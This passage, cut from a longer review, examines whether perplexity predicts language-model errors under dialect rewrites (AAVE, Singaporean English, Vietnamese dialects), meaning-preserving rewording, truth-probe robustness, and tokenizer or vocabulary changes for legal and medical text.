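| Random capitals | 1.41 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| 5% of characters replaced | 1.36 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| Translated into Yoruba | 1.26 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.23 |
| Translated into Khmer | 0.38 | 0.04 to 1.23 |

Dropping 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than AAVE did but lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for AAVE. Inserting characters produced almost the same perplexity as AAVE and also lowered accuracy by less than half as much. A warning system based on perplexity would have flagged the question with missing characters first, although the AAVE question was more likely to get a wrong answer. These results agree with the typo control in ReDial and extend it to more models, though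 with essentially the same questions.

The low ratios at the bottom of the table probably reflect how tokenizers split the text. Alternating capitals break words into small pieces, which can lower the perplexity per token even though hardly any training text is written that way. The same probably happens with Khmer, which many tokenizers cut into very short fragments, so its ratio of 0.38 does not mean that the models are better at Khmer than at English.

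The small losses from noise and translation are surprising, since some of these models are tiny and Yoruba is scarce in most training text. Accuracy can't fall far when a model is already guessing on many multiple-choice questions, which may have hidden some of the effect. The same would apply to AAVE, so this cannot easily explain why AAVE caused the largest loss. However, Yang did not repeat every experiment with different random seeds, so differences of a point or less deserve little weight.

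For every kind of alteration, the average surprisal of the text the models generated changed by less than 0.03 nats. A monitor that flagged answers with unusually high surprisal would therefore probably have missed the loss of accuracy on AAVE.

Yang also examined what the models would learn from the two versions. A text's gradient describes how training would change the model's internal numbers to predict the text better. If a model treated the two dialects as the same content, the gradients for a matched pair should be more similar than those for two unrelated standard questions. They were less similar, averaging 0.35 compared with 0.57, where 1 means identical directions. Dropping 15% of the characters gave 0.36, about the same as AAVE.

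The result reflects differences in form more than differences in understanding. Next-token training rewards predicting exact words, so different spellings and grammar will require different adjustments even when the meaning is the same. Alternating capitals disrupted the gradients even more, at 0.29. The similarity of a pair's gradients was also unrelated to whether the model answered both questions correctly, with a pooled correlation of −0.01. Because Yang trained no models, these measurements do not show when a gap arises or whether continued pre-training on dialect text would remove it.

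### How much of the gap comes from the tokenizer

A standard tokenizer may store "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. In a collection of tweets with human-written standard versions, Yang found that AAVE used more tokens per word than the standard versions under every tokenizer tested, by an average of 0.07. The ranking of dialects by tokens gained or lost was almost the same across tokenizers released over seven years, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's.

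However, token counts do not explain the perplexity gap. Yang compared five dialects using text generated from standard English by grammatical rules. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than the standard versions but had the highest perplexity of the five, at 4.0 and 4.9 times the standard value. AAVE and Appalachian English needed more tokens, but their perplexity was lower, at 3.1 and 2.1 times the standard value.

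Part of this pattern may come from averaging. Singaporean English often omits articles and prepositions, which are among the easiest tokens to predict. In an invented example, a standard sentence has 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 2.5 nats, for a total of 50 nats. If the dialect version drops two tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.3 nats, and nothing else changes, 49.4 nats remain over 18 tokens and the average rises to 2.74. Perplexity goes up by about 28%, although no word has become harder to predict. Extra fragments in AAVE can have the opposite effect. But a 28% rise is far too small to explain a fivefold difference.

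To test more directly whether the usual tokenization causes the gap in accuracy between dialects, Yang split the questions into single characters for nine instruction-tuned models, leaving the models and their vocabularies unchanged. "Building" and "buildin'" were then both processed one character at a time, so the gap should have shrunk if the usual tokenization had caused it. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant overall change.

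The test also compared the models' uncertainty about the next token throughout each question. This uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, so it is related to surprisal but does not depend on which token follows. The models were more uncertain on the AAVE version in 93.0% of pairs under both ways of splitting the text. The paper's introduction describes the input-side gap as narrowing under character-level reading, but the results section reports no systematic narrowing.

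Yang reports a correlation of +0.001 between input and output. This correlation compares two changes caused by the switch to characters, the change in the dialect gap in uncertainty while the model reads the question and the change in the dialect gap in uncertainty at the answer. The near-zero value indicates that altering the tokenization affected the two gaps independently. It does not show that input perplexity is unrelated to performance, because the calculation includes neither input perplexity nor accuracy.

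The experiment makes it unlikely that the tokenizer is the main cause during use. The tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because all nine models learned English through ordinary tokens. If frequent splitting made dialect spellings harder to learn, feeding the trained model single letters would not fix this.

### Studies in which perplexity and accuracy line up

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a closer match between the two measures. They converted benchmark questions into six dialects with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to standard English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, and measured perplexity with a separate model trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

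The table covers BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google users, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each loss is an average over the three models and includes questions that the rules left unchanged.

| Dialect | BoolQ: perplexity ratio | BoolQ: points lost | SciQ: perplexity ratio | SciQ: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Appalachian | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
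| Southern US | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| AAVE | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Indian | 5.4 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Singaporean | 12.8 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 2.0 |

Singaporean English had the largest rise in perplexity and the largest drop in accuracy on both benchmarks, and the other dialects followed in nearly the same order. Within one benchmark, perplexity was a good guide to which dialect would cause the most errors. But no single perplexity threshold would suit both benchmarks, because perplexity rose about 25-fold on SciQ while accuracy fell 2 points, and about 13-fold on BoolQ while accuracy fell 4.5 points.

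Perplexity and accuracy may agree within a benchmark largely because both reflect how much text the program altered. Its rules for Chicano English changed only 3,656 of the 9,348 BoolQ questions, while those for Singaporean English changed 9,323. If each alteration adds some surprisal and some risk of error, dialects with more alterations will have higher perplexity and lower accuracy. Perplexity would then be a rough count of edits of a similar kind. That is compatible with the failure of perplexity as a way to compare AAVE with typos, since those edits differ in kind.

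Pan and colleagues also report much larger losses, of up to about 20 points, but these need careful interpretation because they count only questions that a model answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of such answers when the questions were in Singaporean English. Its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both dialects, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, around 850 of each. With four options per question, many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and almost any rewording would have changed which questions it guessed correctly.

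Three grammatical rules caused much of the drop in accuracy: replacing "there is" with "it is", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and turning "you" into "y'all". GPT-4o mini correctly answered that one may not drive with a beer in Texas, but gave the opposite answer when the question began "can y'all". On questions that a given rule applied to and that the models had answered correctly in standard English, that rule alone caused at least 45% of the drop caused by the full set of dialect rules.

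*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) was the second study to find agreement. The researchers had people from six dialect regions rewrite each of 400 standard Vietnamese items, producing 2,400 rewrites. They measured perplexity with one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tested the accuracy of ten instruction-tuned models. For items where the model had to find the answer in a passage, they gave partial credit for overlapping words.

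| Dialect group | Perplexity relative to standard Vietnamese | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.42 (a gain) |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.73 |
| Quang Binh to Thua Thien Hue | 3.33 | 6.17 |

The two columns give almost the same ranking. Standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern variety, and the northern rewrites had slightly lower perplexity and slightly better scores than the originals. This is some of the best evidence that perplexity can track a dialect's distance from the training text and that this distance affects performance.

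The same data show no such order among tasks. Multiple-choice reading questions had the smallest rise in perplexity, a factor of 1.44, but the second-largest loss, 2.55 points. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.24, but the loss was the smallest, 1.45 points. Finding answers in a passage had the largest loss, 5.21 points. In that task the question was in dialect but the passage stayed in standard Vietnamese, so the model had to match different words for the same thing, a difficulty that the perplexity of the question alone does not measure.

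The ranking also fits the weaker models better than it fits GPT-4o, the strongest model tested. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average, and its largest loss, 2.0 points, was on the southern dialect, whose perplexity under the small Qwen model was only moderately raised. With 100 items per task, a difference this small could be chance, but the result does not support using a very small model's perplexity to predict a much larger model's errors.

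Imperfect rewriting could explain part of the agreement between perplexity and errors. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly did and 6.5% did not. If rewrites changed the meaning more often in the dialects furthest from the standard, perplexity and errors would both rise there for a reason unrelated to the models. Tran and colleagues report these judgements only for the whole collection. They also caution that a larger shift in perplexity need not cause a larger loss.

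### Rules, speakers and machine translation

The way researchers produce dialect text affects both measures. Rules take little effort to apply, give repeatable results and are easy to analyse one at a time. They also keep the meaning close to the original. Yang found a similarity above 0.98 between standard sentences and their rule-generated versions, compared with 0.92 between tweets and their human rewrites and an average of 0.41 between unrelated texts.

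Multi-VALUE's rule-generated text differs from what speakers write because, as a deliberate stress test, it applies uncommon rules more often than they would. Even a model that had learned AAVE perfectly would assign low probability to some of the resulting sentences, so their perplexity reflects artificiality as well as unfamiliar dialect. This probably inflates the 25-fold rise for Singaporean English on SciQ.

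Using rules to convert questions into dialect can also understate the loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAVE grammar to the standard ReDial questions. Performance generally fell further as the features became denser, but even the densest versions lowered it less than the human rewrites did. Phrases like "wrap it up" help explain the difference, because grammatical rules do not produce them. Pan and colleagues accept that their own figures may understate the loss for this reason.

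Human rewrites are better evidence of what a dialect speaker would experience, but they control for fewer other differences between the two versions. One annotator wrote each ReDial question and another checked it, so personal habits may have shaped some of the wording. A rewrite can also introduce an ambiguity that would confuse human readers too. None of the model comparisons includes AAVE speakers' accuracy on the rewritten questions, which would be the most direct check.

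Some researchers use a language model to translate benchmarks into dialect. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences for each of five English dialects, had it rewrite 12 benchmarks, and asked native speakers to rate a sample. They discarded rewrites that stayed too close to the original, to make the test harder. The results were uneven. DeepSeek-v3, an open Chinese model, scored 61% on school mathematics problems in AAVE and about 90% in standard English, but with step-by-step reasoning the gap shrank to about 6 points. On one programming test, it did better in Chicano English than in standard English.

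Machine translation is a particular problem for comparing perplexity between dialects, because text written by one language model tends to have low perplexity under others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 real AAVE tweets and uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write the standard versions. Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 67.7 on AAVE continuations of these tweets and 15.5 on standard ones, a ratio of 4.4. On ReDial, where the standard questions came from existing benchmarks, the same model's ratio was 1.9. Some of this difference could be because tweets are less formal than exam questions, but the machine-written standard text probably widened it too.

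As a test of consistency, six models also labelled each tweet and its standard version as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, 13% to 48% received a different label in the standard version, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest perplexity on AAVE of the six but changed its label most often, while Gemma 3 had the second-highest perplexity and changed its label least often. The models have different tokenizers, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable, and a changed label doesn't show which of the two labels was wrong.

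These English comparisons mostly rearrange or respell words that a model has learned. A dialect may also have words that the model never learned, in which case unfamiliar wording can't be separated from missing knowledge. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They were right 4.24% of the time on average, and the best, Llama-3.3 70B, reached only 6.27%. The same models correctly defined 86.89% of a set of English words. The English words were not translations of the Mainz ones and may have been more common, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that the models lacked the dialect's vocabulary.

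## Reworded inputs with the meaning held fixed

A dialect rewrite gives one alternative version of a question and changes spelling, grammar and vocabulary together. Within the standard language, researchers can write a hundred versions of one instruction, or damage a sentence a little more at each step, and record how a model does on each version. The earliest of these studies reworded instructions, while later ones reword true and false statements and check whether the model's internal activity still separates the two.

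### A hundred versions of one instruction

Small changes to an instruction can greatly change a model's accuracy. Meta's OPT 175B, an early open model, sorted news articles by topic with 40.9% accuracy when the instruction was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions with lower perplexity work better.

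For each task, the researchers wrote 4 to 13 instructions by hand, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back. This produced 94 to 178 instructions per task. They then combined each instruction with the same 1,000 examples and averaged the perplexity of the full prompts, leaving out the answers. Because the examples were the same, their content cannot explain differences in perplexity between instructions. The researchers would have learned little by searching the training text directly, because only 9 of the 108 instructions for one news task appeared there word for word.

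The table gives the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy, where negative values support the hypothesis. It also gives the change in accuracy, in points, from replacing the hand-written instructions with the three that had the lowest perplexity.

| Task | OPT 175B: correlation | OPT 175B: change | BLOOM 176B: correlation | BLOOM 176B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
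| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | +10.2 | −0.51 | +10.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.42 | −5.7 | −0.21 | +1.0 |
| Emotions in tweets | −0.32 | −1.1 | −0.55 | +3.6 |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.02 | +3.1 | −0.26 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews | +0.20 | +1.4 | −0.14 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −2.3 | −0.03 | +7.8 |

Most of the correlations are negative, but several are close to zero. The average gain was 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for BLOOM. BLOOM lost many points on AG News because its hand-written instructions scored 63.5%, far above the paraphrases' average of 50.3%. The paraphrases chosen for low perplexity were only slightly better than average.

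The two models' perplexity rankings of the instructions were also similar, although different instructions worked best for each model. On average, the models shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity instructions but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Perplexity therefore leaves out much of what makes an instruction work for a particular model.

Some of the association came from formatting. In single-word translation, instructions that put the word in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results. Among the quoted instructions alone, the correlations for OPT 175B weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38, from −0.44 or stronger overall. An opening quotation mark signals that a single word should follow, which could help the model however common the phrasing was in its training text.

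The hypothesis covers only reasonable instructions, meaning fluent ones that describe the task. A line from a nursery rhyme has very low perplexity but gives the model no information about news topics. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) put a short Chinese phrase with a blank in front of each customer review and had a model fill the blank with one of two words. On shopping reviews, "[very/not] pleased" had a perplexity of 14 and an accuracy of 73%, while "[yellow/green] black" had a perplexity of 29 and an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. The phrase about colours would be useless however common it was, so its low accuracy is not evidence that familiarity helps. Among the three phrases that expressed an opinion, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on three of the four review collections.

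Gonen and colleagues checked whether poor paraphrases explained their results. After annotators removed the unreasonable instructions for AG News, the rank correlation between perplexity and the score of the correct label weakened from −0.68 to −0.54 for OPT 175B. An association remained, but only across different wordings of the same instruction.

### Familiar wording and difficult questions

Comparing questions from different tasks brings in differences in difficulty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FAMICOM*, combined familiarity *f* and complexity *c* into one score:

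FamiCom = fᵃ · c⁻ᵇ

After a search, they set both exponents to 1. To estimate complexity, they showed the model human-written examples and then asked it how many steps a question would take. They tested the score on Mistral 7B with multiple-choice questions from 28 tasks, pairing each question with three worked examples from other tasks, for about 100,000 combinations. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.43 for familiarity, 0.70 for low complexity and 0.85 for the combined score.

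For the 0.43 correlation, Li and colleagues measured familiarity by taking the 20 tokens with the highest surprisal in each prompt and averaging the similarity between their vectors, because this correlated better with accuracy than plain perplexity did. The reported p-value of 0.002 fits a correlation of that size across about 50 group averages; across 100,000 separate questions, it would be far lower. So even the 0.85 does not mean that the score can tell which individual answers are wrong.

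Complexity added less when the score was used to choose among five descriptions of the same task. Choosing by the score raised average accuracy across five tasks by 4.6 points compared with the original description, while choosing by perplexity alone raised it by 3.3 points. This fits the larger experiment, since difficulty varies much more between tasks than between descriptions of one task.

### Reading true and false from internal activity

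A model may answer an oddly worded question incorrectly even though it still represents the fact correctly inside. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, by Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, tested for this with truth probes. As a language model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). The list for the last token can carry information about the whole statement. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list as input and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers train the probe on labelled statements and leave the language model unchanged.

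Haller and colleagues used three methods to judge whether statements were true. The first was a linear probe, which computed a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and the second was a probe that used a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model in a prompt whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked true statements above false ones.

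The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the researchers joined each question to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the statements in five ways:

- typos, with 1 to 5 random character changes per statement;
- stray punctuation marks, inserted every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters;
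- inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have", in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*;
- negation, which reverses whether a statement is true;
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of a dataset and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. A low AUROC therefore means that the true and false statements had become harder for that kind of probe to separate, rather than that a probe had merely learned the original wording.

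### Checking perplexity against OLMo's training text

Perplexity was meant to stand for distance from the training text, and for OLMo 7B, an open model trained on the public corpus Dolma, Haller and colleagues could check this. They counted how often each sequence of six tokens in a statement occurs in Dolma. For a statement with m such sequences g₁ to g_m, the score is the logarithm of their average count:

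score = log[(1/m) Σ c(gᵢ)]

Across 12 versions of True-False, the correlation between this score and perplexity, both averaged within each version, was −0.69. Versions whose word sequences were more common in Dolma tended to have lower perplexity. A 95% interval would run from roughly −0.2 to −0.9 even if the 12 points were independent, and they are not, because several versions differ only in how strongly the same damage was applied.

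Part of the correlation arises because typos affect both measures. A statement of 20 tokens contains 15 overlapping sequences of six, and changing one token in the middle alters six of them, probably into strings that Dolma hardly contains. The same typo raises surprisal. The check therefore confirms that perplexity rises when statements stop resembling the training text, but it doesn't show that perplexity can rank undamaged statements by familiarity. The check also counts wording rather than facts, unlike the counts of documents that link a subject with an answer.

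For OLMo 7B Instruct, AUROC fell as the sequence counts fell, which matches the overall result with perplexity. The slope was 0.91 for the neural probe and 0.36 for P(True), positive because a higher count means a more familiar text. The paper says the decline is more pronounced by this measure, but it compares these slopes with Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity slopes of −0.46 and −0.64. OLMo's own perplexity slopes were −1.37 and −0.54, both steeper than its count slopes.

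### How far separability fell

On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as average perplexity rose, with reported slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True). The next table gives the neural probe's slopes for six of the ten models.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
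| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The Llama and OLMo slopes are all negative, but the Gemma slopes are mostly close to zero, so the decline is less universal than the paper's summary suggests. The slopes' sizes are also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor equals the correlation and cannot go below −1. If perplexity kept something like its original units, a model whose perplexity barely rose would have a steep slope even after a modest loss of AUROC. That could partly explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama looks so fragile, although its P(True)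 slope on True-False was only −0.37, shallower than the smaller model's −0.64.

The separation also declined with rewording on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form. On these questions, the neural probe started from a higher AUROC but had a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. The probe's slope of −0.53 is far from the −1.76 in the table, perhaps because the two analyses covered different MMLU topics.

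The drop in AUROC did not match the rise in perplexity for every rewording. Typos, punctuation and inverted word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more sharply without measurably raising perplexity, so a monitor that relied on perplexity would have missed the translated statements. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the two probes' AUROC, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True).

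### Why common topics did not hold up better

In the MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell more steeply with rewording on topics whose original wording was more familiar, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure made knowledge robust. The 11 topics with the lowest perplexity had an average slope of −1.16, compared with −0.45 for the 11 with the highest. High school world history, for example, had a perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, while sociology had 16.0 and −0.57. Haller and colleagues conclude that adding more training text may do little for robustness.

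Statement length is another possible explanation. Statements in the 11 low-perplexity topics were on average about four times as long as those in the 11 high-perplexity topics. Long passages tend to have lower perplexity, and a few typos barely change their average. If the slopes depend on raw perplexity, the same loss of AUROC will look steeper for longer statements. A low starting AUROC also distorts the comparison. Virology has a slope of only −0.05, but its AUROC started at 0.59, so it had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues excluded a small Llama model from their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

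The perplexity of exam questions is a poor measure of how much text about a subject the model has seen. History questions, for example, may have low perplexity because they quote long passages of ordinary prose. A test of whether models answer reworded questions more reliably when the facts are common would need counts of the documents that state each fact, and questions of similar length.

### Twelve averages and damaged meanings

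Each point used to fit these slopes is the average of a whole altered dataset, so the type of alteration and the level of perplexity change together, and the regression cannot separate their effects. For example, inserting more punctuation raises perplexity, but it also breaks up words and may hide information. A more informative test would compare individual statements with the same type and amount of alteration to see whether the probe fails more often on those with higher perplexity. The typo control in ReDial suggests that the type of change matters as well.

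Some alterations also change the meaning. Changing one random character can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", making a true statement false without changing its label. Adding a punctuation mark every five characters makes a sentence slow to read even for people, and Haller and colleagues do not report how well people judged the altered statements. They acknowledge that such noise is unlike normal use, and explain that it is difficult to automatically generate natural paraphrases that are also far from the training text.

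A less accurate probe does not necessarily mean a wrong answer either. The model may still represent whether a statement is true, but in a form that a small classifier cannot learn from the available examples, or at another token or layer. P(True) also declined, and it is a closer measure of behaviour because it uses the model's own output. But judging a statement in a fixed format is a different task from answering a user's question.

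### Medical questions in four styles

Natural rewordings caused smaller losses in the most direct follow-up. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question-answer pair in four styles, producing 4,000 texts. A question might read "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" (HF is heart failure) in the style of a clinical note and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" in the colloquial style.

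They trained linear probes for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using only the textbook style, and tested the probes on new questions in every style. The perplexities come from Gemma 2 2B. The last column shows how much of the probes' AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing, was lost.

| Style | Perplexity | Average AUROC | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.775 | none |
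| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 17% |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 0.696 | 29% |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 52% |

Perplexity ranked the four styles correctly but predicted the size of the losses poorly. It was only 20% higher for clinical notes than for colloquial questions, yet the loss was nearly twice as large. Mishra and colleagues' description of the signal as largely robust to style is fair for the patient questions, but on clinical notes, which a hospital system would process every day, the probes lost half of their lead over guessing.

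The probe was trained only on textbook questions, so these losses include its own unfamiliarity with the other styles as well as any change inside the model. Probes trained on all four styles did better on the three non-textbook styles, by 0.061 on average. Mishra and colleagues also picked the best layer for each style using the test results, which made the losses smaller. With one layer chosen on textbook questions alone, the average drop grew from 0.095 to 0.160.

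Unfamiliar formatting did not explain why the textbook-trained probes lost 0.21 AUROC on MedMCQA, a second exam collection, taken from Indian medical entrance exams. The loss had initially seemed to support perplexity as a predictor, since the collection's average perplexity was 124.5. Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 of the questions in the format of MedQA while keeping the answers unchanged, and AUROC went from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the loss came from how the exam writers wrote the wrong options, which the question's perplexity would not reflect.

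The probes also did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones for every model and style. This suggests that a rare subject does not necessarily make true and false answers harder to separate, but the evidence is weak because only 38 of the 500 questions concerned rare diseases, and these were identified with a keyword list.

### Other reasons for a probe to fail

In another experiment, ordinary paraphrasing reduced a linear probe's performance almost to chance. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted a linear direction on TruthfulQA questions in models further trained on wrong answers. AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, whether they replaced words, changed the sentence structure or were translated into another language and back. The direction was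 not refitted for the paraphrases, so the models may still have represented the distinction even though the direction did not transfer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that a probe can fail even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the same activations.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated versions. The probes transferred well in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored true negations as false and false ones as true, with an AUROC near 0. Poulis and colleagues attribute the early failure to surface features such as the word "not". This helps reconcile conflicting reports about negation, since Haller and colleagues saw no loss in performance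 when they trained new probes on the negated statements.

Probes may also detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations, which can produce false answers as well as true ones. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) adds that the signal comes mostly from information passing from the question to the answer when the model knows the fact, and more often from patterns within the answer when the fact is little known. A drop in a probe's AUROC could therefore reflect a change in the kind of fact as well as a change in wording.

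### Whether the answers change

Measuring a model's answers avoids the problem of interpreting probes. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) took tests of whether one sentence follows from another and damaged the sentences, for example by removing nouns or shuffling words. They also searched OLMo's training data for exact sequences of 13 tokens from each item. If resemblance to the training text protected a model from the damage, its answers should have been less affected on items whose first sentence appeared there. The difference was clear in only 7 of 80 comparisons across four open models, and not always in the same direction.

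That result concerns exact exposure and is only weak evidence about general familiarity with a style. Removing all the nouns also destroys information that any reader would need, and the researchers could not search the training data of two of the four models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a better explanation in the tests, where words such as "not" often reveal the answer even in the damaged text.

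Paraphrases that keep the meaning can lower accuracy too. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded school science questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks and usually found only modest changes in overall accuracy. But in some cases, the answers to more than 23% of questions switched between right and wrong depending on the phrasing. Gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others, so average accuracy hid most of the changes. The models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, which suggests that they had learned the fact but produced it only for some wordings.

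## Changing the vocabulary or the training and measuring again

Instead of rewording the question, researchers can keep the test text fixed and change the model, either by giving it a vocabulary that suits the domain or by training it on more text from that domain. If unfamiliarity causes the errors, either change should reduce them. If perplexity also tracks the part of that unfamiliarity that causes errors, the changes that lower perplexity most should reduce errors most.

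### How tokenizers split specialised terms

In *KL3M Tokenizers*, Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025) measured how many tokens general tokenizers split legal and financial terms into. They built the KL3M tokenizer from court opinions, government documents, company filings and patents, and compared its token counts with those of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers.

| Term | KL3M | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
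|---|---|---|---|
| certiorari (an order calling up a case for review) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| habeas corpus | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| stare decisis | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| EBITDA (a measure of company profit) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 42 U.S.C. §1983 (a federal statute) | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The Llama 3 counts are probably one too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 3 splits "EBITDA" into "EB", "IT" and "DA", just as GPT-4o does, so the fourth token counted is likely a marker that Llama 3's tokenizer puts at the start of every text. After that correction, the average legal term takes 6.7 tokens under Llama 3, 6.5 under GPT-4o and 4.2 under KL3M. For financial terms, the averages are 3.3, 3.2 and 3.1, so the 39% advantage that Bommarito and colleagues report for KL3M over Llama 3 almost disappears.

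The differences are smaller for whole documents than for legal terms. KL3M used 14% fewer tokens than GPT-4o on federal statutes and 8% fewer on company filings, but 1% more on general text. Bommarito and colleagues left tests of trained models to future work, so the counts don't show whether splitting harms a model's performance.

Medical words split in the same way. Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, found that Llama 2 splits "cardiomyopathy" into six tokens. Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary is four times as large, still splits it into four: "card", "i", "omy" and "opathy". Fertility rose from 1.23 on news articles to 1.45 on medical abstracts for Llama 2, and from 1.07 to 1.21 for Llama 3.1. The larger vocabulary lowered fertility on medical text to about Llama 2's level on news, but medical text still split more than news.

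### Adding medical and legal words

Vocabulary adaptation gives such words their own tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Balde and colleagues added medical words to the vocabulary and set each new word's embedding to the average of its old pieces' embeddings. They then continued pre-training on 20,000 medical abstracts to improve the new embeddings. Because further training might help by itself, they also trained versions of the models that kept the old vocabulary. These versions are a fairer baseline for the adapted models than the original models, which had neither the new vocabulary nor the further training.

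The models summarised medical research in answer to a question. The main score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the longest sequence of words that a summary and a human-written reference share in the same order. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were each evaluated on four tests. The better of two adaptation methods beat further training alone in seven of these eight comparisons, with a median gain of 0.8 points and a maximum of 5.2. Choosing the better method after seeing the scores inflates this result. Taken separately, one method beat further training alone in six comparisons and the other in four.

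If splitting caused the trouble, the gain should be larger on documents full of badly split words. With Llama 3.1 it was larger on all four tests, including one where it was 8.4 points on those documents and 1.1 on the full set. With Llama 2 it was larger on only two. Those documents are the top tenth of each test set, roughly 40 to 100 documents, so a few summaries can shift the average.

Results for other models were weaker. At least one adaptation method beat both the original model and further training alone in 7 of 12 comparisons for Qwen-2, but in only 1 of 12 for Mistral, whose vocabulary is as small as Llama 2's. Medical experts rated about 93% of the adapted models' summaries as faithful to the source, compared with 83% for the original models. That comparison leaves out the version with further training alone, so the improvement may not be due to the new words.

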